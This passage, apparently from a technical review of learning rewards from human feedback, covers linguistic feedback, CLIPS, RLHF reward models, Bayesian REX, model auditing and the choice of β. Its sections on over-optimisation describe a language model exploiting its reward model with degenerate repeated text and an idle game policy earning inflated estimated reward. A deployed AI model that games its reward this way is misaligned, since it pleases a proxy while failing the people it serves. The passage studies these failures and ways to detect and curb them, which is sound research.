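| Action part only | 52.8% |
| Reward part only | 57.8% |
| Both parts | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

Most of the improvement over the action-only model came from treating the words as a description. The action part helped more as a game went on, because customers kept mentioning the same few features, while each new choice of flight was evidence about all eight features. It also helped with terse requests such as "the cheaper the better". If the assistant could always pick the better of the two parts, it would reach 62.9%, so a fixed α leaves some of the evidence unused.

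These figures probably overstate how well all the models perform, since Lin and colleagues tested them on the 91 highest-scoring games, where the players had communicated best. The customers were also given their weights, whereas people may not be able to state their own preferences so readily.

The model represents its posterior over the weights as weighted samples and updates it after each request. It chooses a flight using the posterior mean, which gives the highest expected reward here, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem.

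### Ordinary comments from teachers

People who watch a robot work make requests, but they also praise it, complain, and explain what it should have done. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners that accept any such comment and don't use a choice set.

Their method reduces a comment to two things: a sentiment score, ζ, and a list of the features the comment is about, f. It finds the features in one of three ways:

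| Kind of comment | Example | Features it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Those of what the learner just did |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | Those of the behaviour the teacher names |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Those the teacher mentions |

The learner then treats the sentiment as a noisy measurement of how much those features are worth:

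ζ = f · w + noise

where w is the list of reward weights. With a bell-curve prior over w, the update for a comment about a single feature has the same form as the Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley used for pushes:

μ_new = μ + K(ζ - μ), with K = v / (v + σ²)

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the learner's belief about the weight, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Sumers and colleagues set the prior mean to 0, the prior variance to 25 and the noise variance to 0.5. A standard sentiment program, with its output multiplied by 30, scores the comment "The light-blue squares are high valued" at 13. K is then 0.98, so the estimated value of a light-blue square rises from 0 to 12.7, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. No object in their game was worth more than 10, so one vague comment leaves the learner nearly certain of an impossible value. This does limited harm in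 the game, where the learner mainly needs to tell good objects from bad ones, but the width of the posterior is a poor measure of how much the learner knows.

### Three learners and their human teachers

The game was played on a field with 20 coloured shapes, each worth between -10 and 10, clustered in the four corners. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect shapes without seeing their values. The teacher, who could see the values, then sent comments. Each pair played ten rounds.

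Sumers and colleagues first collected 1040 messages from 104 pairs of people. Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in only 6%, so a system built only to follow commands would have missed most of what the teachers said. The teachers tended to start by describing which objects were valuable, then shift to praise as the learner improved.

The experimenters then built three artificial learners:

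- The literal learner uses the update above, with a classifier to sort comments into the three kinds and a word list to find the features.
- The pragmatic learner adds two rules. It treats a neutral comment such as "pink circles" as praise, with a score of 15. After every update it also makes a second, negative update to all the features that the teacher did not mention.
- The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the comment and the objects collected.

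The pragmatic learner's second rule assumes that if a feature had been worth collecting, the teacher would probably have mentioned it. This is a shortcut for reasoning about what else the teacher could have said. Under reward-rational choice, the learner would derive this inference from a list of possible comments, but here the experimenters wrote the rule by hand and tuned its strength.

After balancing good and bad rounds, the experimenters had only 388 left to train the network on, and they multiplied these by swapping colours and shapes in 36 ways. The network returns a single set of weights for each comment. To combine several comments, the experimenters fed these weights into the same bell-curve update with a noise variance of 0.5, so the spread of the result reflects their assumption rather than anything the network learned.

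They paired each of 148 new teachers with one of the three learners, and also replayed the comments from the earlier human pairs. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Replayed comments | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | n/a | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner performed nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. It did better than the literal learner by a statistically significant margin, while the network and the literal learner did not differ reliably. As the rounds went on, live teachers became more helpful than replayed comments because they could respond to the learner's mistakes.

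In a further test, the learners received comments drawn at random from all the teachers instead of from a single teacher. With descriptive comments alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2, the network 53.2 and the literal learner 40.6. The network seems to have handled the habits of individual teachers poorly, which matters for a robot that will mostly hear from one household. It also misinterpreted negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad", because they were rare in its training data.

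### A language model as the likelihood

The word lists in this game worked because there were only a few colours, shapes and corners to talk about. A large language model can cover far more ways of phrasing a request. CLIPS, the system introduced in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), uses one for the likelihood and Bayes' rule for the rest of the inference.

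CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal g and plans for both themselves and the robot, choosing joint actions by the Boltzmann formula. Now and then the person tells the robot part of the plan. The robot combines what it sees with what it hears:

P(g | actions, utterance) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g) × P(utterance | g)

To find the last term, CLIPS works out the next few steps of the plan for each goal and keeps the important ones, such as handing over a key. It forms short commands from random selections of these steps. The language model, after seeing a few examples of commands and their English versions, gives the probability that a person would express a command in the words the robot heard. CLIPS then adds up the possibilities:

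P(utterance | g) = Σ P(utterance | command) P(command | g)

The language model never has to guess the goal or make a plan. It only judges how well some words fit a command.

The same multiplication applies to the room example. The instruction "Keep off the rug" alone raised the probability of "protect the rug" to 0.49, and watching one detour alone raised it to 0.62. Together they raise it to 0.75.

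The plan covers both the robot's actions and the person's, but CLIPS treats only the person's as evidence about their goal. If it used both, a robot that had not moved yet would treat its own stillness as a sign that the person has a goal that needs no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as an application of reward-rational choice, but CLIPS assumes that the person weighs consequences only when choosing a plan, not when choosing what to say. The person then mentions some of the plan's steps at random. CLIPS can therefore help even when an instruction leaves out steps. In one problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach a gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

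The experimenters wrote 30 problems in a puzzle game with keys, doors and four gems, and 25 in a simulated home with between 6 and 12 possible tasks. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, and with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They also asked 100 people to judge problems from the puzzle game. "Correct help" is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right:

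| Method | Probability of true goal, puzzle | Correct help, puzzle | Probability of true goal, home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | n/a |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | n/a |

The first three rows give the most informative comparison, because those systems differ only in the evidence they use. Using words alone worked better than using actions alone, and using both was clearly better than either. CLIPS's inferences about the goal also closely matched the average human judgement, with a correlation of 0.93. The comparison with GPT-4V is less useful today, since much stronger models have replaced it. It was also uneven, because CLIPS had an exact description of the game and a planner, while GPT-4V had written rules and a picture.

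CLIPS keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them. In another problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. One leads to both gems the person might want, so CLIPS unlocks that one without having to decide which gem the person wants.

CLIPS can consider every possible goal because there are so few. It plans separately for each goal and considers every command that could have led to the utterance, which would take too long if there were many goals or commands. Its hypotheses are also mostly about the end result the person wants. To learn how much the person minds a scuffed rug along the way, it would also have to consider a range of possible penalties for scuffing it. The framework allows this, but it would multiply the hypotheses.

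CLIPS also never asks what the person meant. It evaluates each action as if the true goal will be known from the next step onwards, so a question appears only to waste time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over the robot's possible future beliefs instead, which would let it work out when asking "which red key?" is worth the delay.

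## A person who compares: from Atari clips to language models

People can often tell which of two options they prefer even when they would struggle to describe what they want. Comparisons are also the simplest reward-rational choice, because the person sees both options and the modeller has nothing to guess. For two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(τ₁ preferred | r) = exp(β r(τ₁)) / [exp(β r(τ₁)) + exp(β r(τ₂))]

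= 1 / (1 + exp(-β [r(τ₁) - r(τ₂)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It is Luce's rule for two options. The denominator has only two terms, and the machine adds up the rewards along each trajectory instead of planning.

The second line of the formula shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters, so anything the trajectories share cancels. In the room with the rug, both routes end at the goal, so preferring the long way round (L) to the straight route (S) gives the same posterior as the push did: 0.44 for "protect the rug", 0.12 for "rug does not matter" and 0.44 for "goal worthless". Repeating the comparison would eventually rule out "rug does not matter", but the other two would stay equally probable.

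The machine can learn about the goal only by offering a trajectory that doesn't reach it. If the person also prefers L to staying put (N), the probabilities become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19. One demonstrated detour gave almost the same result, because the person chose L over both alternatives at once.

### Keeping one reward instead of a posterior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on people's preferences, relies on the same formula. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe the standard procedure:

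1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and record which response people prefer.
2. Train a neural network, called the reward model, to give a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Use the reward model to improve the responses. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, further training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores.

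If y₁ is the preferred response in each pair, step 2 maximises

Σ log [1 / (1 + exp(-[r(x, y₁) - r(x, y₂)]))]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood that reward-rational choice uses. The rationality coefficient β disappears because the network can absorb it into the scale of r. RLHF therefore uses the same model of the human as the Bayesian methods, but it usually keeps only the best-fitting reward function.

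In the room example, after the person has preferred L to S, "protect the rug" and "goal worthless" fit equally well, so a method that keeps only one reward has to choose between them arbitrarily. The robot then either takes the detour or stays put, with no sign that the other reward fit just as well. A posterior would show that the value of the goal is still uncertain. It would also show which question to ask next, since comparing L with N would remove 0.30 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.22 for repeating the first question.

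With language models, dropping the posterior can do more damage, because step 3 searches for high scores. A reward model tends to be accurate for responses like those in its training data and unreliable for others, so a hard enough search finds responses that the reward model scores far too highly. This is called over-optimisation. In an extreme example from Yang and colleagues, a language model was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. After long training, its answer broke down into repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model gave this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement gave it -0.9. Without a posterior, there is no way to tell from the 7.1 alone whether it rests on evidence or on a guess about unfamiliar text.

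### Bayesian reward extrapolation

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used comparisons to compute a posterior over rewards for Atari games, six years before QVIRL did so from demonstrations alone. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), starts from demonstrations that someone has ranked and treats each pair as a Bradley-Terry choice.

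Sampling all the parameters of a large network would still be slow. Brown and colleagues therefore first train a network to turn each screen into 64 features. It learns them from the rankings and from several tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen, or guessing which action the player took between two screens. They then freeze everything except the last layer, which leaves a weighted sum:

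r(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of a screen and w lists their weights. The total reward of a demonstration is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over all its screens. The computer calculates Φ once per demonstration and can then test each new set of weights with a few multiplications. Generating 100,000 samples from 12 demonstrations (66 pairs) took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor for each sample.

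The players in the demonstrations were poor, and the rankings came from the true game scores instead of human judgement. The machine never saw the scores themselves. Brown and colleagues trained one agent on the posterior mean and another on the most probable reward. They compared both with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to ranked demonstrations:

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX |
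|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1332 | 5505 | 5870 | 3336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1119 | 961 | 1033 |

Every agent beat the best demonstration, which is possible because rankings show the direction of improvement as well as how the players behaved. The posterior mean did better than T-REX in three games and worse in two. This is weak evidence for keeping a posterior, since the two methods also learned their features differently.

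When data is scarce, good demonstrations are more useful than rankings. On random 6 × 6 grids, standard Bayesian IRL lost 0.03 in value after five optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX lost 0.42 after five ranked random ones. With ten or more demonstrations, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Catching a policy that does nothing

The posterior was more useful for judging policies than for training them. To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues found its average feature totals and multiplied them by each sampled set of weights. This gave a distribution over how good the policy might be, and they used its 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. They tried it on agents at different stages of training, and on a policy for Beam Rider that never presses a button:

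| Beam Rider policy | True score | Steps survived | Mean estimate | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent | 481 | 1373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Strongest agent | 2587 | 2965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | -1557.1 |

The idle policy survives until the emulator times out. Under the mean reward, each step earns a small positive reward, and 100,000 steps add up to the best estimate in the table. But under some plausible rewards each step is slightly harmful, which the 5th percentile shows.

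The length of the game probably explains much of this. Any disagreement about the value of a step grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a good policy that plays for a long time can look risky too. That happened in Breakout, where the idle policy never releases the ball:

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean estimate | 5th percentile | Mean, two more rankings | 5th percentile, two more rankings |
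|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | -370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | -5.0 | -13.5 |

At first, the cautious estimate ranked the best policy last. No demonstrator had come close to its score, so the rankings did not rule out that hitting the higher bricks was bad. Brown and colleagues then added one game played by this policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one played by the idle policy, ranked below them. Both estimates became sensible. But the experimenters already knew which two policies to ask about and what the right answers were.

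A test with human players avoided the effect of length by using four Beam Rider demonstrations of 1000 steps each. In one, the player moved and fired as if playing but tried not to hit anything. Bayesian REX ranked all four in the order of their true scores, so its reward function depended on more than survival and shooting.

The samples differ only in the last layer, so they don't capture uncertainty about the 64 features. If those features omit something that matters, every sampled reward function omits it too, and the cautious estimate doesn't account for the error.

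### Auditing a language model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use the same likelihood to infer which reward function explains how training changed a language model. They take a model before and after RLHF, have both versions complete the same prompt, and treat the tuned version's text as the preferred option, although no person compares the two. The inferred reward therefore describes what distinguishes the two versions' outputs, which may include unintended side effects of the training.

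In the main experiment, the original reward came from an automatic toxicity classifier, so the inferred reward could be checked against it. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings, and each completion was about 20 tokens long. The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage of the audit infers a posterior. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses internally to represent a text, and variational inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight. In a second experiment, the original reward came from a model that scores helpfulness. The last row below gives the probability that a randomly chosen good text gets a higher inferred reward than a bad one:

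| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned version's text ranked higher | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Good text ranked above bad text | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The reward for toxicity was clearly recognisable, particularly in the larger model, while the one for helpfulness was harder to recover.

The second stage tests whether the posterior is trustworthy. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's volume by the log determinant of its covariance matrix. For the 1B model, the log determinant was -196 after single-round inference and -897 after five rounds, which they describe as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity.

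That claim is too strong. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2048 numbers in this model's hidden state, the change means the typical standard deviation fell by about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five parts, so the extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation. The share of pairs ranked correctly did not improve (76.0% for the single round and 75.2% for five).

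A further check in this stage looks at unfamiliar text. The variance of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, and Bou and colleagues conclude that the reward model "is aware of its own uncertainty". But for a weighted sum with independent weights, the variance is

Var[r(o)] = Σ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)²

where φᵢ(o) is the i-th feature of text o and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight. They had shifted each feature to average zero over the training data, so this formula is itself a kind of squared distance from the centre of those data. A high correlation was almost inevitable, and it does not show that the reward is wrong where the variance is high. A better result came from prompts into which they had inserted irrelevant keywords. The variance picked out the affected completions with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The average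 inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.71.

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues retrain the original model on the inferred reward. With the posterior means from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. With the mean from round one, the model avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. These results are good evidence that the later rewards were usable. They are weaker evidence for the value of a posterior, because the retraining used only the mean, and Bou and colleagues did not compare that mean with a single best-fitting reward trained on all five rounds.

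### Does uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

A posterior doesn't make a language model cautious by itself. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, a machine that maximises expected reward needs only the posterior mean, however uncertain it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one common Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning even raises the score of an uncertain response. It replaces the reward with

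r_optimistic = η log E[exp(r/η)]

where E averages over the posterior and η is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original language model. Averaging exponentials is the step that made the 2008 approximation of maximum-entropy IRL overvalue lottery tickets, and here it overvalues responses that might be excellent. Caution requires a separate assumption. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can shift the posterior towards low rewards, at a cost set by η. This reverses the signs:

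r_pessimistic = -η log E[exp(-r/η)]

If the posterior is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the result is μ - σ²/(2η). The formula also covers two simpler rules. It approaches the mean as η grows and the worst plausible reward as η shrinks to zero. For example, suppose that ten reward models score a response, and that eight of them give it 5 and two give it -5:

| Rule | η = 10 | η = 0.5 |
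|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Optimistic | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Pessimistic | 2.05 | -4.20 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 2.2 | -13 |
| Worst score | -5 | -5 |

The variance penalty works well for large η, but for small η it gives a score far below that of any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small groups of reward models, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few models, and with five its typical error is about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it cannot show how well any of these rules works in practice.

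Yang and colleagues tested a similar penalty in best-of-n sampling. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on preferences generated by a larger model, which stood in for human judgement. They estimated the reward model's uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best parameters and makes it wider in directions where the fit worsens slowly. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1000 prompts. As n increased, the ordinary reward model's choices eventually got worse by the larger model's standard. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty reduced the problem considerably. Averaging several reward models also helped, and combining the two methods worked better still. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues also claim a benefit in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

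Other groups have found that the uncertainty estimates are poor. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts, Gleave and Irving trained groups of language reward models in 2022 and found that the models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. Choosing comparisons by this disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suggest that the models were too alike because they started from the same language model. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by varying the pretraining as well, but over-optimisation remained because the models still shared some faults.

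More recent work has not settled the matter. The method in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty during reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a 93.6% reduction in reward-hacking incidents, using a method that allows for both noise in people's labels and unfamiliar situations. But that result comes from gridworlds, where the true reward is known and the possible behaviours are few.

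Uncertainty penalties also cannot correct an error that the comparisons support. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), people tend to prefer long responses to concise ones, and reward models can pick up this bias. If the data consistently favour length, every plausible reward function will too, so the functions will agree about long responses and the penalty will be small. More comparisons of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty further. Removing the bias requires a different model of the human, in which length can sway a person's choice without being part of what they want.

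## Several kinds of feedback at once

A household robot might watch someone cross a room, hear a remark about the rug the next day and feel a push a week later. Reward-rational choice makes this evidence easy to combine, because each kind of feedback has a probability under the same candidate reward functions. Jeon and colleagues simply multiply the probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

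Each factor is a Boltzmann formula with its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient. In the room with the rug, the long way round (L) and the instruction "keep off the rug" together gave "protect the rug" a probability of 0.75. The full calculation, with β = 1 for both, is:

| Candidate reward | P(L \| r) | P("keep off the rug" \| r) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
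| Rug does not matter | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Combining kinds of feedback helps most when one kind rules out reward functions that another leaves possible. Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a simulated robot arm weighs efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1371 possible weightings. A designer's reward function works in two training scenes, but many other weightings produce the same behaviour there and different behaviour in two test scenes. Showing the robot an improved version of one path rules out some of these. After one comparison between two paths, all the remaining weightings lead to the best path in all four scenes. Jeon and colleagues chose the feedback themselves, so the example shows that the three kinds can complement each other, but not how often they will.

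The product rule assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed. Suppose the person pushes the robot off the straight route (S) and onto L, and the software records the push as both a correction and a comparison. The rule then counts one judgement twice, so the probability of "rug does not matter" falls to 0.04 instead of 0.12. People also adapt what they say to what they have already shown. Someone who has just demonstrated the detour may not bother to mention the rug, and a robot that treats their next remark as a fresh choice among all possible remarks will misread the omission.

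### Which kind to ask for

If the robot can ask for feedback, it has to choose what kind to ask for as well as which question to ask. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing by expected information gain, as active inverse reinforcement learning does for demonstrations.

Before the robot has seen anything in the room, its options compare as follows, where N means not moving:

| Request | Expected gain |
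|---|---|
| Demonstrate a route | 0.63 bits |
| Compare S with N | 0.56 bits |
| Compare L with S | 0.39 bits |
| Give one of the three instructions | 0.36 bits |
| Compare L with N | 0.28 bits |

A demonstration is the best single request, but if it takes the person twice as long as a comparison, asking them to compare S with N yields more information per minute. Jeon and colleagues note that such demands on the person are easy to add to the criterion.

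The experiment used eight gridworlds of 25 × 25 cells, four for requesting feedback and four for testing the result. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of each cell. The robot made ten requests, and the results are averages over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons ruled out fewer at a time but eventually narrowed the set further. A robot that could request either kind ended up with lower regret (the reward lost by planning with the inferred reward function) than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer requests than one limited to comparisons. In two earlier systems, one for Atari games and one for motion planning, the designers had fixed the order, with demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

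In the experiment, however, the robot chose the request that would leave the smallest set of possible reward functions, rather than the one with the highest information gain. The simulated person never made mistakes, and each answer eliminated every reward function that contradicted it. The robot used the average size of the remaining set to judge demonstrations and the worst case to judge comparisons. The worst case is never smaller than the average, so this rule favours demonstrations. The rule cannot explain all of their early advantage, because that advantage also appears in the results for robots limited to one kind of feedback.

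### Choosing the room as well as the question

Some uncertainty remains whatever kind of feedback the robot requests. If every possible path in a room ends at the goal, no demonstration, comparison or correction there can show what the goal is worth. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Feedback in one environment can constrain the weights only in directions where two possible trajectories differ. If possible trajectories in a second environment differ in a new direction, some reward functions will fit all possible feedback from the first environment and still contradict feedback from the second.

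They use this result for machine teaching, where a teacher who knows the true reward looks for the smallest set of evidence that would teach it to a learner. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, lists all the constraints that feedback could produce in any of the training environments. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until it has covered them all, then picks feedback within those environments in the same way.

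They generated 50 small gridworlds and 50 mazes with lava, held out ten of each for testing, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. In the gridworlds, the policies learned from the selected feedback lost nothing in the held-out environments, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. In the lava mazes, they lost almost nothing. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left clear losses in both. The average number of environments used shows how much each kind depends on variety:

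| Kind of feedback | Selected by the method | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Comparisons | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Emergency stops | 8.9 | 11.0 |

Emergency stops needed the most environments because each stop compares a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself. But in the lava mazes, randomly chosen stops worked better than randomly chosen comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch it.

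The teacher in this study makes no errors and already knows the true reward. A robot that is still learning the reward can't select evidence this well, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what each kind of feedback could achieve.

### What the choice of kind reveals

When several kinds of feedback are available at once, the kind a person chooses is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice. Modelling it accounts for the possibility that the person could have pushed the robot instead of switching it off, which the basic model of the off switch leaves out.

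Their model has two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback, then an option within that kind:

P(c, i | r) = P(i | r) × P(c | r, i)

P(i | r) = exp(β₀ vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the person's expected reward from using feedback of kind i, given how well they usually choose within it. The coefficient β₀ describes how reliably they pick the best kind, which is separate from how reliably they use it. For example, someone might correctly decide to push a heavy robot but then push it clumsily.

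A one-stage version is enough to show the effect in the room. Suppose that the robot sets off on S and the person switches it off. With β = 1, the posterior depends on whether the person could also have pushed it onto L:

| Candidate reward | Only the switch available | Push also available |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.56 | 0.83 |

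This means the robot should stay put when it is switched back on. The detour is now worth -0.49 on average, compared with 0.33 when only the switch was available.

Jeon and colleagues tested the two-stage model in a gridworld with a goal and some lava. A simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. In the other, a correction was better. A robot that took the meta-choice into account learned more in both. In the first layout, it became more confident that lava was bad, and in the second, it learned more about the importance of the goal, because the person had chosen not to stop it. It also had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀.

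The model can mislead the robot if the person does not weigh the kinds of feedback against each other. They may have used the switch because it was nearer, or because nobody told them that the robot responds to pushes. The correct posterior is then the one in the "only the switch" column, and a robot that treats the choice of the switch as further evidence will wrongly give up on the goal. In a further simulation, Jeon and colleagues varied both the person's β₀ and the value the robot assumed. When the person picked at random (β₀ = 0), assuming that they had weighed the kinds distorted the posterior badly and led to high regret. When the person's β₀ was 2.5 or more, the value the robot assumed made little difference to its posterior. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice when people seem to be bad at it.

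Surprisingly, assuming the correct β₀ did not always give the lowest regret. This may be because they measured regret by planning for a reward function drawn at random from the posterior, instead of for the posterior mean. A posterior that is too confident in a good guess can score better on this measure than an accurate one.

The inference also depends on how much effort each kind of feedback takes. If a push takes the person 2 units of effort and pressing the switch takes none, the probability that the goal is worthless is 0.67 rather than 0.83. Jeon and colleagues mention that the model could include effort, but they leave it out of their experiments. To use the meta-choice well, a robot needs information about which kinds of feedback the person thought were available and how much effort each would have taken.

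### A separate β for each kind

People may be good at answering comparisons and bad at steering a robot arm, so the product rule needs a separate β for each kind of feedback. The value of β matters less with a single kind, because rescaling the rewards can compensate for a change in β. With two kinds, rescaling the rewards cannot change the ratio between the two βs, which determines how much each kind counts.

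Many earlier methods used the same value of β for every kind of feedback, often 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead estimate β from a calibration exercise. They tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable under the Boltzmann formula.

At the best β, the model's choices have the same average value as the person's. Suppose someone who is told to reach the goal and protect the rug takes the detour nine times and crosses the rug once. Their choices are worth 1.7 on average, which gives a β of about 1.1.

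The result applies only to rewards on the same scale as those in the calibration. It also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal about as carefully as their own. Ghosal and colleagues chose the procedure for its simplicity because they wanted to find out whether a good estimate of β is worth having.

Their simulations used 10 × 10 grids with four colours of tile and 1000 candidate reward functions. They estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default β of 1 and did about as well as the true value. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

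### Why overestimating β does more damage

Overestimating people's reliability led to much worse policies, while underestimating it did little harm. This is because a high β makes mistakes almost impossible under the true reward. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(-βΔ).

Suppose that a person who wants to protect the rug slips up once and walks straight across it. The robot's belief in the true reward then depends heavily on the β it assumes:

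| Assumed β | P(protect the rug) after one slip | P(protect the rug) after one detour instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.62 |
| 5 | About 3 in 10 million | 0.99 |

With a β of 0.2, the robot learns slowly, but a single mistake barely misleads it. With a β of 5, the same mistake makes it almost certain that the rug does not matter. Three later detours would bring the odds back to about even, but until then the robot has no reason to be cautious or to ask.

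Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe with a perfect demonstrator, because no reward would be more likely than the true one at any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is not true in general. Suppose "protect the rug" is the true reward, and we add a candidate under which crossing the rug subtracts 40 instead of 4. With β = 1, a detour has a probability of 0.84 under the true reward and 0.88 under the new candidate. The detour is the best choice under both, so favouring the wrong candidate does no harm in this room. Similarly, underestimating β in the simulations made the inferred reward numbers less accurate but hardly affected the resulting policies.

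Fitting β also helped with some demonstrators whose mistakes were not random. One simulated demonstrator was both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different. Fitting β did not help with demonstrators who overestimated their chances, an error that no β describes well.

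### When comparisons beat demonstrations

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is most informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which involve a choice among many options, were the most informative only when people were fairly reliable. For unreliable people, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration, even when both had the same β.

The room gives the same result. The table compares the expected information gain from a demonstration with that from a comparison between S and N:

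| β | Demonstration | Comparison of S with N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 1 | 0.63 bits | 0.56 bits |
| 5 | 1.55 bits | 0.90 bits |

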